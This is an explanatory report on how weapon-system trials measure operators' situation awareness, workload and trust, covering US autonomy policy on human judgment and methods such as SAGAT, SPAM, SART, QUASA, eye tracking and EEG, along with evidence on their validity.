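# Measuring situation awareness, workload and trust of operators in weapon-system trials

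## What do weapon trials measure about their operators, and why?

Armed forces test weapon systems before they field them, and many of these tests have people at the controls. The testers record hits and misses, but they usually also want to measure the operators' situation awareness (what they knew about the situation), mental workload (how hard they had to work) and trust (how far they trusted the machine). Most of the tools for measuring these come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Much of that research began in aviation, where an engineer might want to know which of two cockpit displays keeps a pilot better informed.

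Measures of situation awareness, workload and trust may have a second use in trials of weapons with autonomous functions. United States policy requires that people be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, and high awareness scores, manageable workload and sensible levels of trust could be evidence that they did. Whether they are depends on what happens in a trial and on what the policy means by judgment.

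### Inside a human-in-the-loop trial

A human-in-the-loop trial is a test in which real people operate the system or a simulation of it. In arguments about autonomous weapons, "human in the loop" has a different meaning, usually that a person must approve each attack. In the testers' sense, a weapon that picks its own targets can go through a human-in-the-loop trial as long as a real person supervises it, and a trial of an old-fashioned gun with a gunner also counts.

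In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an army is considering new software for its air-defence crews. The software tracks every aircraft on the radar, labels each one friendly, hostile or unknown, and proposes which to fire at first. The trial team recruits trained operators, often only a few crews because such people are scarce, and teaches them to use the new console. The crews then work through scripted scenarios, some with the software's proposals switched on and some without. In one scenario, an airliner strays from its route. In another, a friendly jet returns with a broken transponder, the radio device that identifies it, while two hostile aircraft approach low from the other side. The team varies the order of the scenarios between crews so that the effects of practice and tiredness are not concentrated in one condition.

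In a simulator, the test team knows the truth about every aircraft because it wrote the script, and it can repeat the same half hour exactly. On a live range, the aircraft and the fatigue are real, but each run costs far more and no two runs are alike. Many programmes combine these approaches in live, virtual and constructive testing, a single exercise that includes real people using real equipment, real people in simulators, and computer-generated forces.

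The console logs every action with its time. The team can use the log to reconstruct each engagement, meaning a single decision to use or withhold a weapon against a particular target, together with its consequences. Holding fire on the airliner is therefore an engagement, as is firing on a bomber. The team also uses the log to count the hostile aircraft stopped and the friendly ones fired on, and to time each decision. The log doesn't record what the operator was thinking, so the team also questions the operators during the run or just after it, gives them rating forms, and has experienced observers sit behind them and take notes. Some teams add eye trackers or heart monitors. They then compare the runs with the software's proposals to the runs without them.

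The purpose of measuring operators changes over a weapon's life. During developmental testing, engineers can still change the design, so a bad workload score may lead to a new screen layout. Operational testing comes later, with ordinary troops in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, and helps decide whether to field the system.

### Awareness, workload, trust and reliance

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. An air-defence operator who notices a new track on the screen has reached the first level. She reaches the second if she understands that the aircraft is descending towards the base and ignoring radio calls, and the third if she expects it to come within missile range in ninety seconds. An operator can succeed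 at one level and fail at another. For example, she may see everything on the screen and still mistake a damaged friendly aircraft for an attacker.

Trial teams measure situation awareness partly because buyers ask for it. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), Green, Armstrong and Mantua of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, note that systems under test are commonly required to maintain or improve it, and that operators with more of it tend to perform better and make fewer errors. They also report that operational testing has no single standard method or metric for situation awareness, so its treatment varies between programmes and is sometimes poor.

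Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's mental capacity. An operator may be comfortable with six aircraft on the screen, but may not be with thirty aircraft and two radio channels active at once. The same half hour can overwhelm a recruit and leave a veteran with time to spare. In its advice on running tests, NASA describes workload more simply as the perceived level of mental effort, and warns that too much leads to hurried work and too little to boredom and complacency. Either can produce errors and leave people poorly aware of their surroundings, so a low score is not necessarily good. An operator whose only job is to press "approve", for example, might report very little workload.

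Trust is an operator's attitude that the system will help achieve the operator's goals in an uncertain situation. Uncertainty matters because operators don't need to trust a system whose answers they can check at a glance. An operator trusts identification software, for example, when they have watched it label forty aircraft correctly and expect it to get the next one right.

Researchers distinguish an operator's trust in the software, which is an attitude, from her behaviour, which they describe as reliance or compliance. Reliance is holding back when the system raises no alarm, as when the software shows no threat to the north and she stops looking there. Compliance is acting when the system does raise an alarm. Trust and behaviour often match, but not always. An operator who thinks the software is mediocre may follow it anyway because she has eight seconds to decide and no other source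 of information. A trust questionnaire would then give a misleading picture of what she did.

An operator's trust should be calibrated rather than simply high, meaning that it should match how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. If the software is excellent with jets and poor with small drones, an operator with calibrated trust would rely on it for jets and double-check its output for drones. The failure that worries people most with armed systems is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence or without checking that evidence. This failure also bears most directly on human judgment.

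### What the policy demands

The American demand for human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous weapon systems, which once activated can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and semi-autonomous ones, which should engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

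A tester cannot do much with that sentence, partly because it sets no level. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, cites a 2018 American government white paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level to suit every case. The duty also applies to the design of the system. A developer has to build a system that *allows* judgment, but operators could exercise none even if the system allowed a great deal.

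The directive also does not require anyone to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 wording supports Horowitz. It does not forbid the class of weapons it defines as engaging targets without further human intervention, but requires senior officials to review them before formal development and again before fielding.

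The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and, as *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes, a review every year after that. One aim of the update, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Just Security, a law and policy site, described the update as still pending in late July. The 90 days ran out at the beginning of September, but no reissued text seems to have become public, so the January 2023 wording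 remains the one to work from, though it may no longer be in force.

Congress has meanwhile moved towards putting the phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a larger demand than the directive's, which concerns design and can be met by pointing to the design. Checking whether people exercise judgment would take evidence about the people, and trial data are an obvious source. The draft is not law, and its final wording may differ.

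Two further developments strengthen the case for measuring operators. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The officials who run Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to speed adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, have said that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems grow and which they cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter of October 2026: "Evidence will decide outcomes." If they hold to that, much will depend on what the evidence includes about operators.

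### Judgment and control

Outside the United States, the more familiar phrase is "meaningful human control". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists it as the British wording alongside the American one. The phrase has no agreed definition, but people who use it generally mean that someone understands the weapon and the situation and has the time and means to step in.

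The United States deliberately chose the word "judgment" over "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that American officials find "control" misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the American delegation gave the example of an operator who might control every aspect of a weapon and yet exercise little, if any, judgment, "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. The delegation added that judgment can also work through automation, and critics of autonomous weapons tend to disagree with that. But the first half of the argument is hard to fault, and a trial should be able to detect the kind of operator it describes.

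If automation can embody human judgment, people exercise some of that judgment before anyone sits down at a console. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which comes from design and testing and depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. The directive also calls for appropriate care from those who authorize or direct the use of a weapon, as well as from those who operate it. For example, a commander might restrict an autonomous interceptor to engaging fast objects flying towards the ship, over a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic, for two hours. She would then have made most of the important decisions already, leaving few to the operator who watches the interceptor work.

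A measure taken at the operator's console therefore captures only part of the judgment that the policy is about. An operator's poor awareness might do little harm if the commander has confined the weapon to a narrow patch of sea, and even good awareness would not make up for a reckless choice of where to send it. Trials could include the planning staff, as some large exercises do, but the standard instruments are designed for a person at a display with a task in progress.

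### A working definition

None of these policies gives a trial team a test it could apply to a single decision. A team could instead use an unofficial working definition: an operator exercised judgment over an engagement if the decision depended on the operator's own assessment of the evidence and would have changed if that evidence had been different. An advantage of this definition is that a team could try to observe whether a decision meets it. A lawyer could fairly ask for more, for instance that the operator weighed the likely harm to civilians, and a philosopher might object that some sound decisions would have been the same under almost any evidence.

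To tell whether an operator is judging the evidence or just approving the software's recommendation, testers have to change the evidence. Suppose the software labels a track hostile and proposes to fire. One operator checks the altitude and the transponder signal, finds that both fit an attack, and approves. Another approves without checking. The log records the same button press at about the same time for both. If the aircraft were instead climbing and sending a civilian code while the software still labeled it hostile, the first operator would refuse and the second would approve again. Some trials therefore include a seeded error, a wrong recommendation that testers deliberately place in the scenario to see whether the operator catches it.

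Under this definition, an operator who agrees with the machine may still be exercising judgment, since someone who checks a sound recommendation ought to accept it. Disagreement alone is not evidence of judgment, because an operator could reject every fifth proposal out of habit. An operator who weighs the evidence honestly but decides wrongly, perhaps with tragic results, has failed in performance but has still exercised judgment.

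### What official test guidance asks for

In September 2019 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued a memorandum on human-system interaction, which was still on the office's public list of guidance in July 2025. The memorandum requires operational tests to measure usability (how easily people can work the system), workload, and the quality of the training they received. It adds situation awareness and trust only for some systems, and judgment is not among the five measures.

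The newer guidance deals with autonomy directly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams non-binding advice. One difficulty listed in its executive summary is that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming (people and autonomous systems working together on a task) "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

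The testing passage of Directive 3000.09, as reproduced in the guidebook's summary, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic trials, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. Testers must confirm that AI components are robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram them on new data. After any later change, testers must make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. These requirements all concern the machine, and the passage does not require testers to find out whether the operators exercised the judgment that the system had to allow.

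The guidebook discusses operators in its chapter on teaming. The department warns there that surveys of users' opinions are not enough, and that older measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters when one person works with several interacting systems. Operators have little experience with such systems. Their mental workload can change sharply when a single system joins a larger network, and their awareness and decisions can change with it. The department also criticises current metrics for depending on single-use test cases that do not treat the person and the machine as partners. It says one risk of poor testing is a gap between what people expect of the system and what it can do, which leaves their trust poorly calibrated.

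For remedies, the department recommends measures of situation awareness on Endsley's three levels, along with measures of communication and of how clearly each side knows its role. Its advice depends on where the human stands:

| Human role | What testers should concentrate on |
|---|---|
| In the loop | Whether the interface communicates the system's recommendations well and lets people make informed decisions |
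| On the loop (supervising) | Whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the human, and whether the human responds effectively |
| Out of the loop | Whether the system works reliably and decides accurately within the human's commanded intent |

The first row comes closest to the question of judgment, but even there the test is mainly of the interface. An interface can let operators make an informed decision, but that doesn't show that they made one. The department suggests accuracy, response time and how far the result met the commander's intent as possible metrics for human-machine collaboration. These all measure the team's performance, so an operator who only pressed buttons would score well on each if the software were very good.

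Some of the advice is also hard to follow with the available tools. The department urges testers to use established, standardized metrics for situation awareness, but one of the few resources it lists is the paper by Green and colleagues, who found no single standard to recommend. Elsewhere in the chapter, the department concedes that validating measures of awareness, role clarity and trust will take significant investment, and that the methods depend on people responding predictably, which they may not do under stress.

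The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets to a human could therefore fall outside both, although the American delegation described this very case, in which a person approves a stream of recommendations. CSIS argues that the department should treat the whole AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike, including software, as a weapon system in its own right. The human-factors problem is the same whether or not the software legally counts as a weapon system.

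Engineers and psychologists built these tools to compare designs and predict performance. A trial team can use them to learn that crews keep better track of the airspace with one display than with another, or that a third radio channel pushes workload too high. An average over a dozen operators is often good enough for this. Certifying judgment would require evidence of how a particular person reached a particular decision, which nobody designed the tools to provide. It would also require a threshold for how much judgment is enough, and the policy does not set one.

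## How is an operator's situation awareness measured?

Testers have to infer an operator's situation awareness from her answers, her own ratings, her behaviour or her physiological responses, because they cannot observe it directly. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) counted 38 tools across fourteen earlier reviews and sorted them into self-ratings, observer ratings, probes (questions with right and wrong answers) and physiological measures. For now they recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. In this freeze-probe method, testers stop the simulation, blank the displays and ask the operator what was going on.

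### SAGAT, from interviews to freeze

The work begins long before the trial, with a goal-directed task analysis. Analysts interview people who know the job and break it down into goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. For example, an air-defence operator has the goal of protecting the base without hitting friendly or civilian aircraft. One decision under that goal is whether to engage a particular track, a radar contact that the software follows over time. To decide, she needs information at each of Endsley's three levels, such as the aircraft's altitude (perception), whether its flight path fits an attack (comprehension) and where it will be a minute later (projection). Green and colleagues warn that the analysis takes a lot of time and effort, but without it a team may ask operators about things that are irrelevant to the job.

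The testers then turn the list of needs into queries. Each must have an answer that the team can establish for the exact moment of the freeze. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, wrote 91 queries for a fairly simple flight-deck simulation (this Endsley is Tristan, not Mica). A first-level query might be whether a certain fuel pump was on. A second-level query might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which participants could work out only if they knew the state of several pumps and how the pumps interacted. A third-level query might be whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds. Scielzo, Wilson and Larson (2019), in *Towards the Development of an Automated, Real-Time, Objective Measure of Situation Awareness*, wrote 27 queries for a simulated F/A-18 fighter intercepting another aircraft,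 ranging from "What is your airspeed?" to "When will you be within 1 mile?"

Freezes should come at unpredictable times, because an operator who expects one can memorise the screen just beforehand. Smith and colleagues used freezes to divide a 24-minute run into twelve stretches of random length, each between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes. Scielzo and colleagues stopped each flight twice, about one third and two thirds of the way through. Their participants flew the same mission twice, so on the second flight they could have guessed roughly when the stops would come and what the experimenter would ask.

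When the simulation freezes, every display goes dark, including the outside view in a cockpit simulator. The operator answers questions from memory, and then the simulation resumes. Scielzo and colleagues designed each freeze to last about two minutes.

The team scores the answers by comparing them with the ground truth, which is what actually happened in the simulation. The simulator's log is enough to score answers about an aircraft's speed or position. Answers that test comprehension are harder to score because someone has to decide what the facts meant. In the F/A-18 study, two instructor pilots reviewed the recording of every flight, worked out the correct answers and graded each response as good, acceptable or unacceptable. They graded separately, then met to settle their disagreements.

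### Scoring one freeze

Suppose the testers freeze the simulation when the software labels track 12 hostile and proposes to fire. In the script, the label comes from another unit's four-minute-old report. The aircraft has since begun to climb away from the base, and an airliner is passing close behind it. The testers show the operator a blank map with only track 12 marked and ask her six questions. The questions and answers below are invented, but they follow the SAGAT procedure.

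| Query | Level | Ground truth | Operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What identity does the software show for track 12? | 1 | Hostile | Hostile | 1 |
| What is the source of that identification? | 1 | Another unit's report | Our own transponder check | 0 |
| How old is the identification? | 1 | About four minutes | Less than one minute | 0 |
| Does the flight path fit an attack on the base? | 2 | No | No | 1 |
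| Would firing now endanger civilians? | 2 | Yes, the airliner | No | 0 |
| Where will the track be in 60 seconds? (Mark the map.) | 3 | 12 km north-east | 11 km north-east | 1 |

Half the queries concern identification, because mistakes about it can be fatal. In 2003 an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Salmon mentions the case in *Situation awareness measurement* and suggests that friendly fire may be linked to operators' awareness of where their own and enemy forces are.

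The team has to make two decisions about the last query before the trial. It has to set a tolerance, perhaps two kilometres, to avoid later disputes about whether an answer of 11 kilometres is close enough to 12. It also has to define the "true" future position, since where the aircraft is in 60 seconds may depend on what the operator does. The usual solution is to use the position the aircraft would reach in the script if nobody intervened.

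The operator scores one out of three for perception, one out of two for comprehension and one out of one for projection, or three out of six overall. She followed the aircraft's movement well but was wrong about where the label came from and how old it was, and she missed the airliner. The overall score is the least useful of these scores, because a colleague who knew everything about the label but nothing about the flight path or the airliner would also get three out of six.

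A single freeze provides far too little data to judge an operator, so the team pools answers from many freezes and operators, by level or by query. Suppose operators give the correct age of the identification in 9 of 24 freezes with the old display and 19 of 24 with the new one. An engineer can act on that result, whereas a combined score might barely change. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detects expected differences between test conditions more often when researchers use it as intended, which includes analysing the results by level or by query.

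The form of the queries also affects the scores. Smith and colleagues used six yes-or-no questions at each level, so guessing would average three out of six. Their participants averaged 4.87. The researchers also adjusted for question difficulty. They gave one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, then subtracted the proportion of all participants who had answered that question correctly. If 90% of participants got a question right, a right answer scored 0.1 and a wrong one scored -0.9. This adjustment helps track how a person's awareness rises and falls, which was the aim of the study. It is less useful to a tester who wants to know whether a crew knew enough, because each score depends on how the other participants did.

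### SPAM, memory and knowing where to look

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses real-time probes, so the operator continues the task with the displays on. A light or voice signals that a question is waiting. She accepts it when she has a moment to spare, the tester asks it, and she may look at the screen while answering. Her score is the time she takes to answer correctly, and a shorter time counts as better awareness. Testers also often record how long she waited before accepting, as a rough sign of workload.

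Suppose a tester asks three operators for the source of track 12's identification. The first remembers it and answers in 1.5 seconds. The second doesn't remember but knows which page to open, and answers in 3.5 seconds. The third searches through the menus and answers in 11 seconds. In a SAGAT freeze, the first would be scored correct and the other two would both be scored incorrect.

Teams that use SAGAT assume that awareness is what operators can still recall a minute or two after the screens go blank, while teams that use SPAM assume that knowing where to find a fact is also a kind of awareness. Which assumption is better depends on the display. An operator has little reason to memorise an altitude that always appears beside the track. But if the age of an identification is two menus down and she has eight seconds to decide, she will probably act on what she remembers, and SAGAT comes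 closer to measuring that.

Moens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is evidence against the common suspicion that SAGAT is really a memory test. However, an operator with an ordinary memory who sensibly relies on the screen for some facts instead of memorizing them will still get queries about those facts wrong.

SPAM lets operators put a question off until things calm down, so the answers come disproportionately from quiet moments, when awareness is probably at its best. In an air-defence trial, an operator is least likely to accept a question in the thirty seconds before an engagement, when her awareness matters most. A slow answer can also mean that she was busy rather than unaware, and Moens and colleagues report correlations between SPAM scores and workload.

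A question can also be a hint. If a tester asks how old an identification is while the display is still on, the operator may look it up, notice that it's stale and decide not to fire. SAGAT has a milder version of this problem, because an operator can go back to the task with the question in mind. Testers reduce it by asking about many different things in each freeze, so that no topic stands out.

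Moens and colleagues cite a review that found harm to performance or an effect on workload in six of 15 studies of SPAM, which questions operators while they work, but in none of 11 studies of SAGAT, which freezes the simulation to question them. Other reviews in their collection describe freezes as intrusive and possibly able to change the awareness they are meant to measure, so it isn't settled which method disturbs operators more.

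### Ratings by operators and observers

Ratings are much cheaper than probes. The best-known self-rating scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which British researchers developed from aircrew's own descriptions of tactical flying. After a run, the operator rates ten aspects of it, usually from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand on her attention: how complex, variable and unstable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as how alert she was and how much mental capacity she had to spare. The other three concern her understanding, including how good her information was and how familiar the situation felt. The testers average each group and combine the averages:

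SA = U − (D − S)

The score is U − (D − S), where U is understanding, D is demand and S is supply of attention. An operator who has had a hard half hour might rate her understanding at 5, the demand at 6 and her supply at 5, which gives 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. Another operator, who spends the same half hour approving whatever the software proposes, might rate her understanding at 4, the demand at 2 and her supply at 5. Her score is 4 − (2 − 5) = 7, three points higher than the first operator's, even though she rated her understanding lower.

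Green and colleagues report the frequent criticism that SART largely measures workload, and the formula for the score helps explain why. SART's developers deliberately included attention because the aircrew they consulted treated it as part of staying aware. This is a reasonable account of how awareness feels to a pilot, but it makes the combined score hard to interpret, so a team that uses SART would do better to report the three parts separately.

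A deeper limitation of self-ratings is that people can't report what they have missed. The operator in the sample freeze thought the identification was fresh, so she would probably have rated her information highly. Moens and colleagues add that people who did well may rate their awareness generously even when it was poor. Green and colleagues accept well-tested self-ratings for a system that might affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it. They advise against relying on surveys when awareness is a critical part of the system.

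Observers can also rate an operator's situation awareness. The Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS) was developed to assess infantry platoon leaders in urban combat training. An expert watches the leader and rates specific behaviours thought to accompany good awareness. A version for air defence might cover whether the operator asks for a second source before acting on an identification, or warns the neighbouring unit about an aircraft heading towards it. The expert can rate these behaviours during the run without interrupting anyone.

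The observer rates behaviour and infers knowledge from it. An operator who checks the age of an identification with a quick glance gets no credit, while one who asks for confirmation out of habit does. The evidence for SABARS is thin. Moens and colleagues found only one study, with 14 infantry participants, in which its ratings correlated positively with SAGAT scores. They also describe a similar scale for surgeons, on which observers agreed well about some skills but poorly about situation awareness, perhaps because so little of it is visible. The scale needs new items for each new job, and Green and colleagues caution that a new version may not predict performance as the published one did.

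### QUASA: do operators know what they don't know?

In a weapon trial, the gap between what operators know (measured by SAGAT) and what they think they know (measured by SART) may matter more than either one. Barry McGuinness of the defence company BAE Systems designed a method to measure this gap, described in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004). The operator reads a series of statements about the situation, marks each one true or false, and rates her confidence in each answer from very low to very high.

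A false statement about track 12 might be "The identification is less than one minute old". An operator who wrongly marks it true with very low confidence knows that she ought to check, but one who does so with very high confidence sees no reason to.

To score the true-or-false answers, McGuinness uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell real signals from noise. An operator scores a hit when she accepts a true statement and a false alarm when she accepts a false one. Her discrimination, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well she separates the two:

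d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose two operators each judge 20 true and 20 false statements. The first accepts 16 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones, so she is right 80% of the time and her d′ is about 1.7. The second accepts 19 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones, so she is right only about 73% of the time, but her d′ is about 1.6. She tells true statements from false ones nearly as well as the first operator but is readier to believe what she reads. Testers call this readiness response bias and report it separately, which is useful when a crew receives reports of varying quality all day.

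One measure of calibration is the operator's average confidence rating minus the proportion of correct answers, with both on the same scale. A positive result means the operator is overconfident.

McGuinness's main test of the method was a two-week multinational experiment in February 2003, in which staff from five countries worked online on a fictional crisis. Every two hours, the 58 players stopped to judge whether each of five statements was true, without consulting each other or the database. People who knew nothing about the scenario had tried beforehand to guess which statements were true, so that the writers could remove giveaways in the wording. A German analyst had also checked that non-native speakers would understand the statements, and an intelligence specialist had confirmed that they mattered to the operation.

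All five national teams got about 71% of the statements right, and their average d′ scores were similar, between 1.1 and 1.3. Team A accepted 81% of the true statements, while the others averaged 68%, because it was more inclined to answer "true", not because it was better informed. It also accepted 45% of the false statements, more than any other team. Individuals differed much more than teams did. Some players had a d′ above 2.0, and a few were below 0.5 and could barely tell true statements from false ones.

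Team A was also the least confident, and its confidence was 0.26 below its accuracy. The exact size of that gap isn't very informative, because it depends on the number assigned to a label such as "very low". Players had to mark "very low" when they were guessing, even though a guess at a true-or-false statement is right half the time.

### Eye tracking and brain signals

An eye tracker records where the operator's eyes rest, for how long, and when they move elsewhere, so a team can follow her attention second by second through a whole run. Unlike probes and ratings, it doesn't require anyone to stop and answer or to form an opinion.

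Scoring the recording takes some judgment. In the F/A-18 study, the instructors watched videos with the pilot's gaze marked on them and graded the scanning. A scan was "efficient" if the pilot's gaze was in the right place at least 90% of the time and the pilot did not overshoot the other aircraft. The threshold for an "acceptable" scan was 70%. Since overshooting lowered the grade, the score reflected both where pilots looked and how well they flew.

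Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, used gaze to test whether pilots knew where their drones were. Five military helicopter pilots in an attack-helicopter simulator assigned tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. Occasionally, an instruction to look at a particular drone appeared on a side screen. The researchers replayed the recordings at a tenth of normal speed and timed how long the pilot's eyes took to move from the instruction to the drone. A pilot who knew where the drone was should look straight at it.

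The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 with three, which Shillig and colleagues read as a sign that pilots were already losing track. But the median fell back to 0.54 seconds with four drones. There were only seven observations with three drones and six with four, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong drone, typically one they had used recently. A team could look for the same kind of mix-up between aircraft tracks. The study covered only the drones' locations, not what they were doing or would do next.

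Moens and colleagues conclude that eye tracking mainly captures perception. A gaze recording can show that an operator's eyes rested on the identification field for half a second, but not whether she noticed that the report was four minutes old or understood why that mattered. Even for perception, the link is uneven. Of ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation. Workload and emotion also change how people look at a screen, as does the light outside the laboratory.

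Researchers hope to learn more about comprehension and projection from brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and Moens and colleagues describe three studies in which EEG measures rose with probe scores. Smith and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Their 31 participants wore an eye tracker, an EEG cap and sensors for heart activity, breathing, sweating and blood oxygen in the brain, and the researchers tried to predict the SAGAT-style scores from these signals alone.

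They reported the results as Q², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Their best model with all six kinds of sensor reached 0.21 for perception, 0.29 for comprehension, 0.34 for projection and 0.41 for the total. With only EEG and eye tracking, the total was 0.48. Models trained on shuffled scores did worse than guessing the average, so the signals contain some information about awareness. How much they contain is less certain, because a simpler way of combining the same signals gave 0.00 for comprehension.

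The study design may also have made the models look more accurate than they are. Each model was tested on new stretches of the simulation, but it had been trained on other stretches from the same people. Smith and colleagues had also averaged each score with its neighbours, so the test scores overlapped with the training scores. A trial team would need a model that works on a gunner whose data was not used to train it. The researchers say the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for operational use, and that the EEG cap takes a long time to fit and is very sensitive to movement.

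### Exercises and live trials

The main difficulty outside the simulator is that most events can't be paused for questions. A headquarters exercise is an exception, because the staff work at computers and the battle is usually simulated. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* (Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-week exercise with an American division headquarters, an American brigade and a British brigade. Twice a day, a questionnaire appeared on every staff member's screen, and the exercise resumed once they had submitted their answers. Each questionnaire had about eight questions from a pool of 33. Everyone got the same questions, but the correct answers differed between units. For example, "Do you currently have troops in contact?" might be true for the British brigade and false for the American one. Experts who were following the simulation supplied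 the correct answers.

The team analysed data from 89 people, far more than in a typical simulator study. In the second week, people who emailed many colleagues tended to have lower situation awareness. The researchers could not tell whether sending messages distracted people or poorly informed people wrote to more colleagues to find things out.

The large scale limited the method. The organisers and the exercise's lead planner fixed the quiz times in advance, choosing points after important events. The questions had to suit everyone, so an intelligence officer and a logistics officer took the same quiz. Only one of the 19 sample questions that Buchler and colleagues print calls for a prediction, of what the enemy would attack in the next two hours. Most of the others concern recent events, such as the last attack or medical evacuation, so the scores largely reflect how well people had kept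 up with those events. Blank answers counted as wrong, so an officer too busy to finish the quiz would have looked uninformed.

Testers can't freeze a trial that uses real aircraft or vehicles, so Green and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is to add a short simulator test to the larger event. The other is to set aside an excursion, a separate part of the trial that lasts less than a day and is more tightly scripted so that the team always knows the ground truth. Only some of the participants need to take part in the excursion, and they answer queries during planned pauses. Both methods measure awareness only in the smaller test, so the team has to assume that it was similar in the main one.

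Another proposed measure needs no pauses. Commanders already issue lists of "essential elements of information", the things they most need to know about the enemy and the surroundings, and units report on them. Testers could compare those reports with the truth. If a sensor operator has 50 known items to find and reports on 40, of which 36 are right, she has reported on 80% of the 50 items and got 72% of them right. Testers can also time how long each report takes.

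Green and colleagues stress that nobody has yet validated this idea, and that in a free-flowing mock battle the team would still need a more tightly scripted excursion to know the true situation. Reports also include only what the operator passed on. She gets no credit for something she saw but had no time to report. If she forwards the software's output without reading it, she still gets full marks whenever the software is right.

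## Do situation-awareness scores predict how well operators perform?

Researchers measure situation awareness partly because they expect, as Green and colleagues do, that operators who are more aware will perform better. Such operators do perform better on average, but researchers disagree about how strong the link is. Mica Endsley, who introduced SAGAT, puts the typical correlation between awareness scores and performance at 0.46. A group at the US Army Research Laboratory got 0.29 from most of the same papers, then 0.26 from a larger set. The lower figures come from better methods, and they limit what a trial team can conclude from a score.

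### How good are the measures?

In reviews covering at least 477 primary studies, Moens and colleagues found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any other tool. Part of that evidence concerns sensitivity, which is how often a measure detects expected differences between test conditions, such as novices versus experts or a cluttered display versus a clear one.

The sensitivity figures come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), which pooled results from 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and their variants. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies. Endsley's headline figure of 94% comes from the 64 of those studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, separate analysis of each level or query, and enough participants. By subtraction, the rate for the other 88 studies was about 80%. The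 rate was 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time probes.

These are good results for SAGAT, but part of the rise from 85.5% to 94% may be due to larger samples rather than how the researchers ran the freezes, because any measure detects more differences when there are more participants. Sensitivity also counts only hits, not false alarms, so a measure that found a difference in every comparison, real or not, would score 100%.

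All the evidence Moens and colleagues found for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. They find this less worrying than it sounds, because those reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many different researchers. They also suspect that published studies use better queries than unpublished ones or everyday practice. This matters for weapon trials because the 94% figure comes from other people's queries, while the trial team usually has to write new ones for a new console.

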